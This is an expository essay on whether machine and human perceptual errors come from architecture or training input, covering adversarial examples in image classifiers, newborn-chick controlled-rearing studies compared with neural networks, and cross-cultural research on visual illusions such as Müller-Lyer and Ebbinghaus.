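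Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best possible attack on a simple packed network and compared it with the attacks that gradient descent finds. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When the network had as many units as categories, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

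Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the answer. With two units for ten categories, the overlaps between categories predicted the attacks' side effects on the scores of other categories with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16. They therefore claim that packing is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is the only cause.

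Packing depends on both the architecture and the data. The number of units is part of the design, but the data determine which features overlap, as the transfer experiments below show. Brains have a limited number of neurons too, so a shortage of units can't by itself explain why people and networks differ.

### What transfer between architectures shows

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture, so attackers don't always need access to the network they want to fool. This suggests that the vulnerability doesn't come mainly from a particular design.

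Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled dataset they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that dataset, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. That fits the idea that attacks transfer when two networks have learned the same faint clues. Nakkiran's attacks follow the same trend, since they hardly transfer and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

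Li and colleagues found that adversarial attacks transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 all trained on labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained on labels and one trained with a contrastive objective. All three designs are convolutional, so this is a narrow test of architecture, but the result agrees with the earlier evidence that networks with the same training diet make similar mistakes.

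Shared data can produce transfer in packed networks as well. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When features occurred independently in the data, the two networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features tended to occur in particular combinations, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. The limited number of units made attacks possible here, and the data determined whether they transferred.

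The entanglement account also predicts that if robust features are more alike across networks, attacks that have to alter them should transfer better. Springer and colleagues found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong label rarely transferred from an ordinary ResNet50, but transferred far more often from one given very mild adversarial training.

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against explanations based on one kind of layer or one pattern of connections, but not against a cause that all these networks share. The same is true of the mistakes that different networks have in common on ordinary test pictures.

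### How robust the best networks are now

Engineers have made networks much harder to fool. These are among the strongest results under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, with the CIFAR figures from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026:

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
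| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The ImageNet figures are for a Swin-L transformer in Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The changes are far larger than those Lu and colleagues used to test their developmental visual diet. Scores under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. One CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a more specialised attack.

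The leaderboard also allows a rough comparison of design and training. One convolutional design, WideResNet-28-10, scores 0.0% under attack after ordinary training and 67.73% after one of the best adversarial recipes, which added 20 million synthetic pictures. Changing the training diet removed most of the error without changing the architecture. The top network is a much larger version of the same design, trained with 300 million synthetic pictures.

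Networks trained to resist adversarial examples lose some accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design. This probably understates the loss, because the ordinary networks' scores came from their original training recipes, and newer recipes do better. The faint-clue account predicts this gap, since a network that has to ignore fragile clues loses some real information.

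Perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 may not be possible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the top CIFAR-10 network, predicts that robustness will level off near 90% as networks and datasets grow. People also made mistakes in a small test on pictures that fooled that network. The paper estimates a human ceiling of about 90%, because some attacks change these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fits.

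### Do adversarial images affect people?

Psychologists have tested whether people share any of this sensitivity. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments on five well-known sets of adversarial images, asking people to guess which label a machine had given each picture. People picked the machine's label over the alternatives more often than chance, even for pictures that look like meaningless patterns. This shows that people can see what might have led the machine to its answer, but not that they would make the same mistake unprompted. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and ran further experiments for *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They report that the agreement is weaker and more variable, and depends on which images and alternative labels the experimenters choose.

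In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples cause people to make real mistakes. They altered pictures in ways that fooled many networks, then showed each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a mask that cut off further processing. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures where the same changes had been flipped upside down. Since the control pictures were altered just as much, general damage to the image can't explain the effect. The changes were large by the standards of the field, and the study tested only brief viewing.

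In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one photograph, each changed towards a different category, and asked a question such as which looked more like a cat. People picked the same version as a network slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. Further tests suggested that people and networks are both sensitive to certain statistical patterns in natural images, and that the details of a network's architecture matter less. This is what we would expect if the faint clues are really in the pictures and people give them very little weight.

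Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, also from 2023, by using adversarially trained networks to design the changes. Modest changes designed with an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but changes of the same size designed with an adversarially trained one often made people report a different category, including one that the experimenters had chosen in advance. People are therefore also sensitive to small changes, though to different ones than ordinary networks are, and adversarial training brings a network's sensitivities closer to theirs.

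Networks that are closer to human perception can still differ from it. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, one answering, say, "golden retriever" and the other "lion". Sixty people chose between the two labels without a time limit. The majority choice of the other viewers matched a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, while each of the four networks matched it 48.6 to 51.3% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because on every picture one network of the pair matched the person's choice and the other did not. It is more informative that none of the four stood out from the rest.

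A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Training had already made all of these networks resistant to small pixel changes, so it had removed much of the original error without giving them human categories.

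## Do animals, people and machines learn alike from the same input?

Researchers can raise a chick in a room with a single object in it and build a copy of that room for a network. They can't control a child's visual experience this strictly. Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, and colleagues have spent more than a decade on such experiments, using a method psychologists call controlled rearing. Chicks and networks raised on the same scenes often acquire the same skill, but on some tests they turn out to have learned different things.

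### A world with one object

Chicks suit the purpose because they walk on their first day and need no parent, so experimenters can control everything they see. In Wood's 2013 study, 35 chicks were hatched in darkness and moved in darkness to bare white chambers with a screen at each end. For a week, the only object each chick saw was one on the screens, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks grow attached to the first thing they see, so Wood could test them without rewards. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from twelve ranges of angles, eleven of them new, while the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object.

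*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that chicks recognized their object 79% of the time from the familiar angle and 69% from new ones, where chance was 50%. They succeeded even when a new view of their object differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did. Wood concluded that newborn brains have powerful object recognition built in.

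To test whether a learner could come to recognise the object from new angles using images alone, the group rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual chick walked around, turned its head and recorded what it saw. The recordings show what a chick could have seen, not what any particular chick saw, and they leave out its wings and feet. Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks without labels on 10,000 of these images per rearing condition, and the best of them recognised the object from new angles about as well as the chicks.

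Transformers looked like a harder case, because they have a reputation for needing huge amounts of data. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained four sizes of transformer on 80,000 images per condition. The learning rule was contrastive, like SimCLR's, but used time: instead of altered copies of one photograph, it matched frames that occur within about 300 milliseconds of each other, because these usually show the same thing. Losses of this kind usually have the form

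L = −log [ exp(*s*(*z*_t, *z*_t′)/τ) / Σ_k exp(*s*(*z*_t, *z*_k)/τ) ]

where *z*_t is the network's representation of frame *t*, *t*′ is a neighbouring frame, *s* measures similarity, and τ sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. The sum covers the neighbour and a batch of frames from other moments. This is the −log *p* of ordinary training, except that *p* is now the probability of picking the neighbouring frame out of the batch. Transformers of several sizes matched or beat the chicks.

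The networks saw fewer different views than a chick but probably trained on each one more. At ten images a second, close to Buckner's estimated rate for people, a chick that sleeps half the time sees about 430,000 images on its first day and three million in its first week. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the fullest account of the method, therefore equates 80,000 images with about four hours of a chick's life. But the networks went through those images a hundred times, for a total of eight million presentations.

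### What the readout contributes

A trained network of this kind can't walk towards an object as a chick can, so the researchers froze its weights and trained a simple classifier, the readout, to tell the two objects apart from the network's representations. The readout learned from labelled images of both objects at eleven of the twelve ranges of angles and was tested on the twelfth. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before testing.

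The readout can score well even when the network is untrained. Pandey and colleagues also tested networks whose weights were still random. A 34-layer convolutional network got 76.1% without seeing any training images, above the chicks' average of about 70%. Matching the chicks therefore means little unless training also improved the score. Training did improve the scores of small networks, from 60.1% to 88.9% for one with ten layers and from 52.5% to 77.2% for one with four layers, which used the time-based rule. The 34-layer network gained only about four points.

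Those figures also separate the two explanations fairly clearly for this one task. Convolutional layers provide part of the skill before any training, and adding layers provides more. Learning provides the rest, and it can make up for what a small network's design lacks. The learning algorithm seems to matter less, since networks also learned the task when each block of layers was trained on its own local objective, without error signals sent back through the whole network.

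Two checks weaken the objection about labels but don't remove it. When the readout learned from only one range of angles, scores fell but stayed well above chance. Pandey and colleagues then dropped the labels. They trained each network to redraw a single object and measured how badly it redrew each test image, expecting the familiar object to come out better. It did for the convolutional network and three of the four transformers, but not reliably for the largest transformer. In the 2023 study, a label-free test gave a score of 62.1%, which was above chance but below the chicks' score.

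### Do the mistakes match?

Because equal scores could hide different errors, Pandey and colleagues compared the pattern of success across the twelve ranges of angles, some of which the chicks found harder than others. The chicks agreed well with one another, and the patterns from random halves of the group correlated at 0.84. Every network trained with the time-based rule, except the smallest transformer, correlated with the chicks' average at least as well as a typical chick did.

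This is the most direct evidence that animals and networks given the same input make similar errors. It is a coarser measure than error consistency because it compares twelve averages rather than individual trials. A network could also do poorly at the same angles without learning as the animals do, because some angles show less of the object.

Lee, Pak and Wood (2021) made an earlier, less impressive attempt in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, which used networks' representations to predict how well chicks would do in each test condition. The best prediction correlated with the chicks' performance at 0.649, and noise in the chicks' behaviour limited the possible correlation to 0.753. Representations from an untrained network reached 0.442. But the trained networks had trained on every test view of both objects, so they had a richer diet than the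 chicks.

### Where chicks and networks part

In a second chick experiment, the object turned in front of a single fixed background throughout training. A learner could take the two as one thing because they always appeared together. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) report in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* that the chicks told them apart and recognised their object on new backgrounds and from new angles.

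They then gave networks virtual bodies to steer around a copy of the chamber. The network earned a reward in proportion to how much of its view the object filled, a stand-in for the attachment that draws a chick to its object. Nearly all the agents learned to approach it. None recognised it reliably on a new background, and with both objects on new backgrounds they chose at random. Garimella and colleagues tried several remedies:

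- larger visual networks
- a simulated retina that responds to change
- a recurrent network with short-term memory
- ten times as much training
- ready-made vision networks, including Segment Anything, which cuts objects out of photographs very well

All of them failed. Some of the ready-made networks did separate the object from the background internally, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the difficulty was in working out which features to use.

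This is stronger evidence for the architecture explanation than most of the visual errors in photographs, because the networks' training input included the useful cue, an object moving against a still background. Babies use motion to work out what belongs together before they can use colour or shape, and so do people who gain sight after years of blindness. The chicks presumably did the same, while the networks did not use the cue. But the networks' upbringing also differed from the chicks'. The networks were rewarded for getting close to the object and never for knowing where it ended, whereas a real chick has many needs and an evolutionary history in which mistaking the scenery for its mother was dangerous. The experiment shows that the same images are not enough to produce the same learning, but not whether the networks lacked the right design or the right objective.

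Changing only the architecture gives a cleaner result. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024), chicks raised with line drawings of an object later failed to recognise it, while chicks raised with the solid version succeeded. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* trained transformers and convolutional networks on both kinds of input with the same time-based objective. The transformers failed on line drawings, as the chicks did, but the convolutional networks learned from them successfully. Because the input and objective were the same, the architecture determined whether a network shared the chicks' weakness.

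### How design can stand in for experience

Chicks raised with one object also later rely on shape over other cues, a preference that standard image networks lack. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether transformers given the same upbringing would do so too, and then removed parts of that upbringing. They tested each network on 16 objects, made from four shapes in four colours, and measured how similar its representations were for objects that shared a shape and for objects that shared a colour. A higher score for shape than for colour means that the network groups objects by shape.

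| Upbringing | Transformer, six layers: shape | colour | Convolutional network: shape | colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Walks around, moves its head | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Keeps its head still | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Jumps from place to place | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Same images in shuffled order | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

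The transformer needed a rich stream of connected views to learn shape, while the convolutional network only needed the images to come in order. The convolutional network's built-in assumption about space replaced much of the experience the transformer needed. Anyone who looked only at the finished networks in the second row would conclude that the two designs learn alike.

Individual results vary. A three-layer transformer learned shape in one of the impoverished worlds. Pandey and colleagues then trained ten more copies in that world, and four learned shape, compared with nine of ten in the full world.

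The networks also had help that chicks don't get, because their training included copies of the images with altered colours. Without those copies, a six-layer transformer trained on head-camera video from adults still preferred colour to shape (0.92 against 0.05). Blurring, cropping and flipping made no difference. Human eyes may have a similar effect to the altered copies, because colour vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze and fades towards the edge. Filtering the video through an artificial retina with colour only in a small central patch led a nine-layer transformer to prefer shape (0.71 against 0.24), but with a larger patch it preferred colour (0.97 against 0.02). A more realistic retina gave mixed results, with no preference on one of three sets of test objects.

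The retina is hard to classify as architecture or diet because it is part of an animal's anatomy but a change of input for a network. The same is true of the infant blur that Lu and colleagues imposed. Architecture and diet are also hard to separate before birth, when waves of spontaneous activity sweep across an animal's retina and amount to a first round of training that networks usually miss. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) report in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* that transformers given something similar organise themselves as newborn brains do. If so, some of what looks like a hatchling's architecture comes from its earlier training diet.

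### A child's view of the world

Experimenters can record a child's surroundings, though they can't control them. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks without labels on 200 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. Across a range of tests, the best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. They learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. Other networks, trained to complete partly hidden pictures, got the outline, texture and colour about right but struggled with detail. Video from two other children gave similar results.

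Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added words to the training data. They used 61 hours of recordings from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours, and trained a network to match video frames with what people were saying at the time. On a test with four pictures per word, the network chose correctly 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7% on the same test. The network's accuracy fell to 34.7% on pictures of objects from outside the child's home, so it had learned to recognize this child's ball and cot much better than balls and cots in general.

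Yuan, in *Beyond learnability*, takes Orhan and Lake's result as a challenge to the need for innate constraints on human visual learning. The result does weaken the argument that a child's experience is too poor to learn from. But it shows little about whether networks and children make the same errors, because no child took the networks' tests. A network that reaches 70% of another network's score may or may not be making the errors toddlers make. The network's input also differed from the child's, because it was trained on recordings of what the child chose to look at, pick up and turn over, and made none of those choices itself.

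### Networks that grew up in unnatural sound

Research on hearing takes the reverse approach, starting with networks that show human-like behavior and testing whether unnatural training input removes it.

People judge where a sound comes from by small differences in its timing and loudness between the two ears, and by how the outer ear filters it. Francl and McDermott (2022), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted to real-world environments*, trained networks to locate sounds in a virtual world with echoes, background noise and simulated human ears. The networks relied on the same cues at the same pitches as people do and gave extra weight to the beginning of a sound, although nobody trained them to imitate people. They also had trouble when several sounds played at once. Networks trained in worlds without echoes, without noise or with artificial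 sounds behaved less like people.

Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics in pitch perception*, found much the same for pitch. Their networks received simulated signals from the auditory nerve, and the best of them reproduced many quirks of human pitch judgments. These quirks depended on both training with natural sounds and the properties of the simulated ear. When the researchers made the nerve's timing less precise, the human pattern disappeared.

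This is about as strong as evidence for the diet explanation can get without controlling what people hear as they grow up. The networks were trained to solve a real problem that ears have to solve, using sounds like those people hear, and this combination produced human strengths and weaknesses. However, both teams searched through hundreds of network designs and kept the ones that performed best, so the designs were not arbitrary. The researchers also built in a simulated human ear. The results fit the view that people's hearing errors mostly result from good solutions to the problems set by their surroundings and their ears, and that many sufficiently capable learners would arrive at the same solutions.

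### People who have never seen, and models that have only read

Some people grow up with restricted sensory input. Someone blind from birth learns what a flamingo looks like mainly from talk and text, as a language model does, but with a human brain.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour. If blind people learned appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do well on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest property to put into words. The pattern of disagreements suggested that blind people instead work out appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, reasoning, for example, that a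 bat has the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This works less well for colour, presumably because closely related animals often differ in colour.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people rated about 4,400 words on many scales, such as how emotional a word is, how much people experience the thing through sight or smell, and how much it involves the hands or feet. The models' ratings were close to people's on scales that have little to do with the body, less close on the senses, and least close on movement. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on the scales related to vision.

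Blind people and text-only models both have gaps roughly where their training diet was thin. Blind people use their hands and feet, so their upbringing should not impair their ratings on the movement scales, where text-only models do worst. The comparison is limited because the blind volunteers sorted animals and the models rated words. Blind people also have touch, hearing and a lifetime of conversation with people who correct them, while a model has read far more text than anyone could. Even so, the blind volunteers' difficulty with colour shows that a restricted diet can cause errors in a normal human brain, as the diet explanation requires. Text-only models might not make the same error, because they might have memorised that flamingos are pink. Giving them the same animals to sort would be a fairly easy way to check whether they misplace the same ones.

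## Do people from different surroundings see illusions differently?

People raised in city flats and people raised in round huts have the same kind of eyes and brain, but they grow up seeing very different things. If the training diet shapes errors, the two groups should sometimes make different ones. Psychologists have looked for such differences mainly with visual illusions, because an illusion pushes people's mistakes in one direction by an amount that experimenters can measure.

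### The carpentered world

In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer drew two lines of equal length and put fins on their ends. On one line the fins fold back like an arrowhead, and on the other they spread outwards like the feathers on an arrow's tail. The line with the spreading fins looks longer.

Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits reported in 1963, and at greater length in a 1966 book, that the strength of this illusion depends on the society a person comes from. Their team tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies, most of them in Africa. Each person saw twelve drawings, in which the difference between the lines varied, and said which line was longer. The strength of the illusion is the percentage by which the line with arrowheads must be longer than the line with spreading fins before people judge them equal. It averaged 19% for adults in Evanston,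 Illinois, and 1% for adult San hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari Desert, according to *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006).

Segall and colleagues proposed that carpentry teaches the illusion. The psychologist Richard Gregory supplied a mechanism. In the far corner of a room, the edges of the ceiling and floor spread away from the vertical edge where the walls meet. On the near corner of a building seen from outside, the edges of the roof and base fold back like an arrowhead. Spreading fins therefore tend to mark an edge that is farther away, and distance matters because

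length ≈ visual angle × distance

where the visual angle is how much of the field of view the line takes up. If two lines take up the same angle and the visual system treats one as 10% farther away, it will also make that line 10% longer. In a room this correction gives the right answer. On paper, where both lines are equally far away, it produces the illusion.

On this "carpentered-world" hypothesis, the illusion resembles a network's texture error, because a clue that people learned from ordinary rooms misleads them on an unusual picture. People who grow up without box-shaped rooms wouldn't learn the clue or make the mistake. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues used the Müller-Lyer results as their leading example of psychology relying too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies.

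### What philosophers made of it

The same illusion was already central to a dispute about whether people's beliefs affect what they see. Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, pointed out that people who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see one as longer. He concluded that vision draws on a small stock of built-in assumptions but not on most of what the person believes. If so, scientists with opposing theories can still agree on what they observe.

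Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that the illusion was an odd example for Fodor to choose. Fodor had accepted the explanation based on corners, and had added that children see a weaker illusion because they have had less experience of corners. If that is right, long training produced the illusion, and someone trained in very different surroundings would presumably not see it. Churchland's real-life example was people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down, who are badly disoriented at first but adjust in about a week.

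In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), Fodor argued that the lenses were a special case. Bodies grow, so the link between eye and hand has to stay adjustable. People wearing such lenses also adapt much less when experimenters wheel them around than when they move on their own. Fodor said nobody yet knew whether long experience changes perception more generally.

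McCauley and Henrich answered that Segall and colleagues had already collected the missing evidence. Children's scores in each society closely followed those of its adults (a correlation of 0.81), so most of the difference between societies must arise before the age of eleven. McCauley and Henrich accept that this doesn't show adults can unlearn the illusion. They compare the illusion to the trouble native Japanese speakers have telling English "r" from "l", which also depends on early experience and persists.

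Fodor's observation alone doesn't show whether an illusion comes from architecture or diet. An image classifier whose training has ended will repeat its errors indefinitely, whether they came from its design or its data, because its weights no longer change. Similarly, the persistence of an illusion in adults shows only that its cause has become hard to undo.

### Does the illusion need carpentry?

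Amir and Firestone (2025) argue in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that culture almost certainly doesn't create the Müller-Lyer illusion, citing five lines of evidence.

**Animals.** In one experiment, guppies learned that swimming to the longer of two lines earned them food. When the lines were equally long but had fins, the fish preferred the one that looks longer to people. Pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons also show the illusion. Alex, a grey parrot who could answer spoken questions about size, reported it in 32 of 50 tests in which people would see it and reported the reverse twice. Dogs in one study did not show it, although they lived in their owners' carpentered homes.

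Laboratory animals often live in boxes, so they too might have learned the illusion from their surroundings. Amir and Firestone reply that the guppies grew up among gravel and plants in a tank with transparent walls. From inside, the fish could have seen at most receding corners, yet their choices fitted the illusion for both arrowheads and spreading fins.

Howe and Purves (2005) photographed grass, trees and gentle slopes and used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point. They then searched the images for places that matched a line with each kind of fin, and calculated the length of the physical object behind each match. Lines with spreading fins tended to come from longer objects. Adding scenes with buildings did not strengthen this tendency.

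This result counts against the carpentry explanation but is compatible with the diet explanation, since nearly everyone grows up with natural scenes. Amir and Firestone draw a comparison with tooth decay, which comes from what people eat but occurs in every known society because everybody eats. An error found everywhere may therefore come from a shared diet. However, they don't commit to this explanation of the illusion.

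The Müller-Lyer illusion survives when semicircles replace the fins and even when the figure consists of nine dots. It also appears when people judge the distance between two faces that look towards or away from each other. These versions are a problem for any explanation based on sharp corners, though not for every cultural explanation.

Suzuki and Arashida (1992) had blindfolded people trace the figure as raised ridges on braille paper. The arrowhead line had to be about 30% longer to feel equal, close to the 28% they measured for sight. In a separate study, people with a stronger visual illusion also had a stronger one by touch. Gregory's mechanism depends on a room's corner looking like a line with fins in the eye's flat image. A finger receives no such image, so the mechanism can't explain the illusion in touch.

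Gandhi and colleagues (2015) tested nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind from birth or soon after because of cataracts. Surgeons replaced the clouded lens in one eye, and the children took the tests shortly after the patch came off. All nine saw the illusion in every version.

Critics of this study, including Henrich, object that the sample is tiny, the measure is crude and nobody knows exactly how much the children had seen before. Amir and Firestone answer that the chance of nine children all picking the expected line by guessing is 1 in 512. They also cite experiments in which people blind from birth, some of whom had never perceived even light, felt the illusion by touch at least as strongly as sighted people did. The main contrary case is a man Gregory studied, who was blind from his first months until an operation about fifty years later and then hardly saw the illusions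 at all. His case is weaker evidence than the nine children because he is only one patient, and half a century without sight may have changed his visual system in other ways.

The evidence from natural scenes and the evidence from restored sight support different explanations. If children see the illusion within hours of gaining sight, they didn't learn it from looking at rooms or meadows. Regularities in natural scenes could still matter if evolution built them into the visual system, which is the account Howe and Purves seem to favour. The children might also have learned something relevant from years of handling objects. But the same research project found that newly sighted people couldn't match shapes they saw to shapes they had felt, so it is hard to see how learning from touch could have affected their vision so quickly.

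The illusion could also have a simpler built-in cause. The figure with spreading fins is longer overall, so a system that partly averages the line with its surroundings will overestimate the line's length. This could happen in sight or touch, and in fish as well as people. Amir and Firestone think the illusion may have several causes, and researchers have no complete explanation.

### Were the old results sound?

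If the illusion does not depend on living in carpentered surroundings, the differences that Segall and colleagues found need another explanation. Amir and Firestone attribute much of the pattern to how Segall's team collected and handled the data.

Interpreters questioned many of the participants, and some researchers weren't sure what people had been told. One experimenter admitted to an impulse to correct answers that didn't fit his expectations. The team also excluded people whose answers seemed confused, who made up more than half of some samples. For example, it excluded people who chose the illusory line every time, but someone with a very strong illusion would do the same. With everyone included, the Zulu sample would have been closer to the Western ones.

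Their measure of carpentry was also weak. One person at each site filled in a questionnaire about the surroundings, and Amir and Firestone found that the replies described rectangular buildings or furniture almost everywhere. Only the Zulu and San samples lived mainly in round dwellings or curved shelters, and the Zulu were slightly more susceptible than average. The Bété of Ivory Coast, who had rectangular houses, doors and windows, were among the least susceptible.

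Other studies also contradict the proposed link. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest peoples of southern India saw a stronger illusion than English participants did. A 1970 study in South Africa found a stronger illusion among rural Xhosa than among urban Xhosa.

McCauley and Henrich defend the original project. Its ethnographers knew the communities well and worked from a 70-page manual. The drawings showed the lines in red, separated from the black fins, to avoid misunderstandings. McCauley and Henrich also argue that if sloppy methods had produced the differences, African farming groups with different languages should have differed from one another as much as they did from Americans, and they didn't. Amir and Firestone answer that translation problems affected only the non-Western samples, and so could have made the Western samples stand out without any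 real difference in vision.

Children saw a stronger illusion than adults in most of the societies with data for both, and the two sides also interpret this differently. Amir and Firestone say that an illusion learned from people's surroundings should instead grow with exposure. McCauley and Henrich take the result as evidence that the important learning happens early. In American data, the illusion weakens from about age five to twelve and then strengthens slightly until twenty. A habit learned before age five could follow this curve, but then the carpentry hypothesis would predict much less about later childhood than it first appeared to.

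Amir and Firestone mainly argue against the claim that culture *creates* the illusion. Their evidence counts less against the claim that surroundings make an existing illusion stronger or weaker. If this second claim is right, the design of the visual system would explain why people make the error, and diet would explain part of its size.

### Circles or rectangles?

Newer evidence for an effect of surroundings comes from the Himba people of northern Namibia. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, by Ivan Kroupin and others, tested the Coffer illusion, a pattern of black-and-white stripes that can be seen as either rows of rectangular panels or a set of circles. Among participants from the United States and Britain, 97% saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba from traditional villages saw only circles or saw circles first. According to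 blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025), 81% of the American and British viewers saw no circles.

The difference is much larger than those in the Müller-Lyer studies, and translation problems would have to be severe to produce it. But probably neither group made an error. Both patterns are in the picture, so a person who sees circles first is as correct as one who sees rectangles first. Like the cat in elephant skin, the Coffer figure reveals a preference. To find a difference in ability, an experimenter would have to ask people to look for the other pattern and count how many could find it.

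Amir and Firestone suggest that effects on two-way pictures like this one may come from attention, which determines what part of a scene people process, rather than from perception itself. This matters less for the diet explanation than for Fodor, because a habit of attention can be learned and can produce errors. *Major urban-rural differences* suggests that exposure to right angles may be responsible, but it compared existing groups, and people in Himba villages and Britain also differ in schooling, how often they look at printed pictures, and much else. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* likewise notes that linking the result to the shapes of buildings would take more research.

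Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, respond explicitly to Amir and Firestone. They tested people in Britain and the United States, in a growing Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages, using several illusions that researchers had assumed to be universal. They report profound differences and argue that cross-cultural work on vision deserves a major research programme. A longer version, *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, adds that rural participants often failed to see things that were obvious to British and American participants, and vice versa. Rogers (2025), in *Culture literally changes how we see the world*, reports that on four of the study's six illusions, the villagers' answers differed overwhelmingly from those of the British and American participants, with the townspeople's answers in between.

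Some of these illusions have a right answer. In the Café Wall figure, parallel lines between rows of offset tiles appear to slope. In the curvature blindness illusion, some smooth wavy lines look like zigzags. Most Himba villagers saw both sets of lines correctly, so the British and American participants were the ones making the mistake. This fits the diet explanation better than the Coffer result does, because people with the same kind of visual system differed in whether they made a mistake at all. The townspeople's results fell in between, which also fits, though moving from a village to a town changes far more than the number of right angles a person sees.

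The evidence from guppies and newly sighted children concerns a different figure from the one Kroupin and colleagues studied, so their findings do not refute it. Some illusions could come with the visual system while others depend on experience.

### More accurate without the city

Answers to the Ebbinghaus illusion can also be marked right or wrong. A circle looks smaller when large circles surround it and bigger when small ones do. In *More Accurate Size Contrast Judgments in the Ebbinghaus Illusion*, De Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues showed eight Himba and eight English adults pairs of these figures and asked them to point to the larger central circle. A 19-millimetre circle among small circles looked the same size to the English participants as a circle of about 20.1 millimetres among large ones. For the Himba, the matching circle was only 19.3 millimetres. When the two central circles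 differed in size, the Himba chose the larger one 96% of the time and the English 83%.

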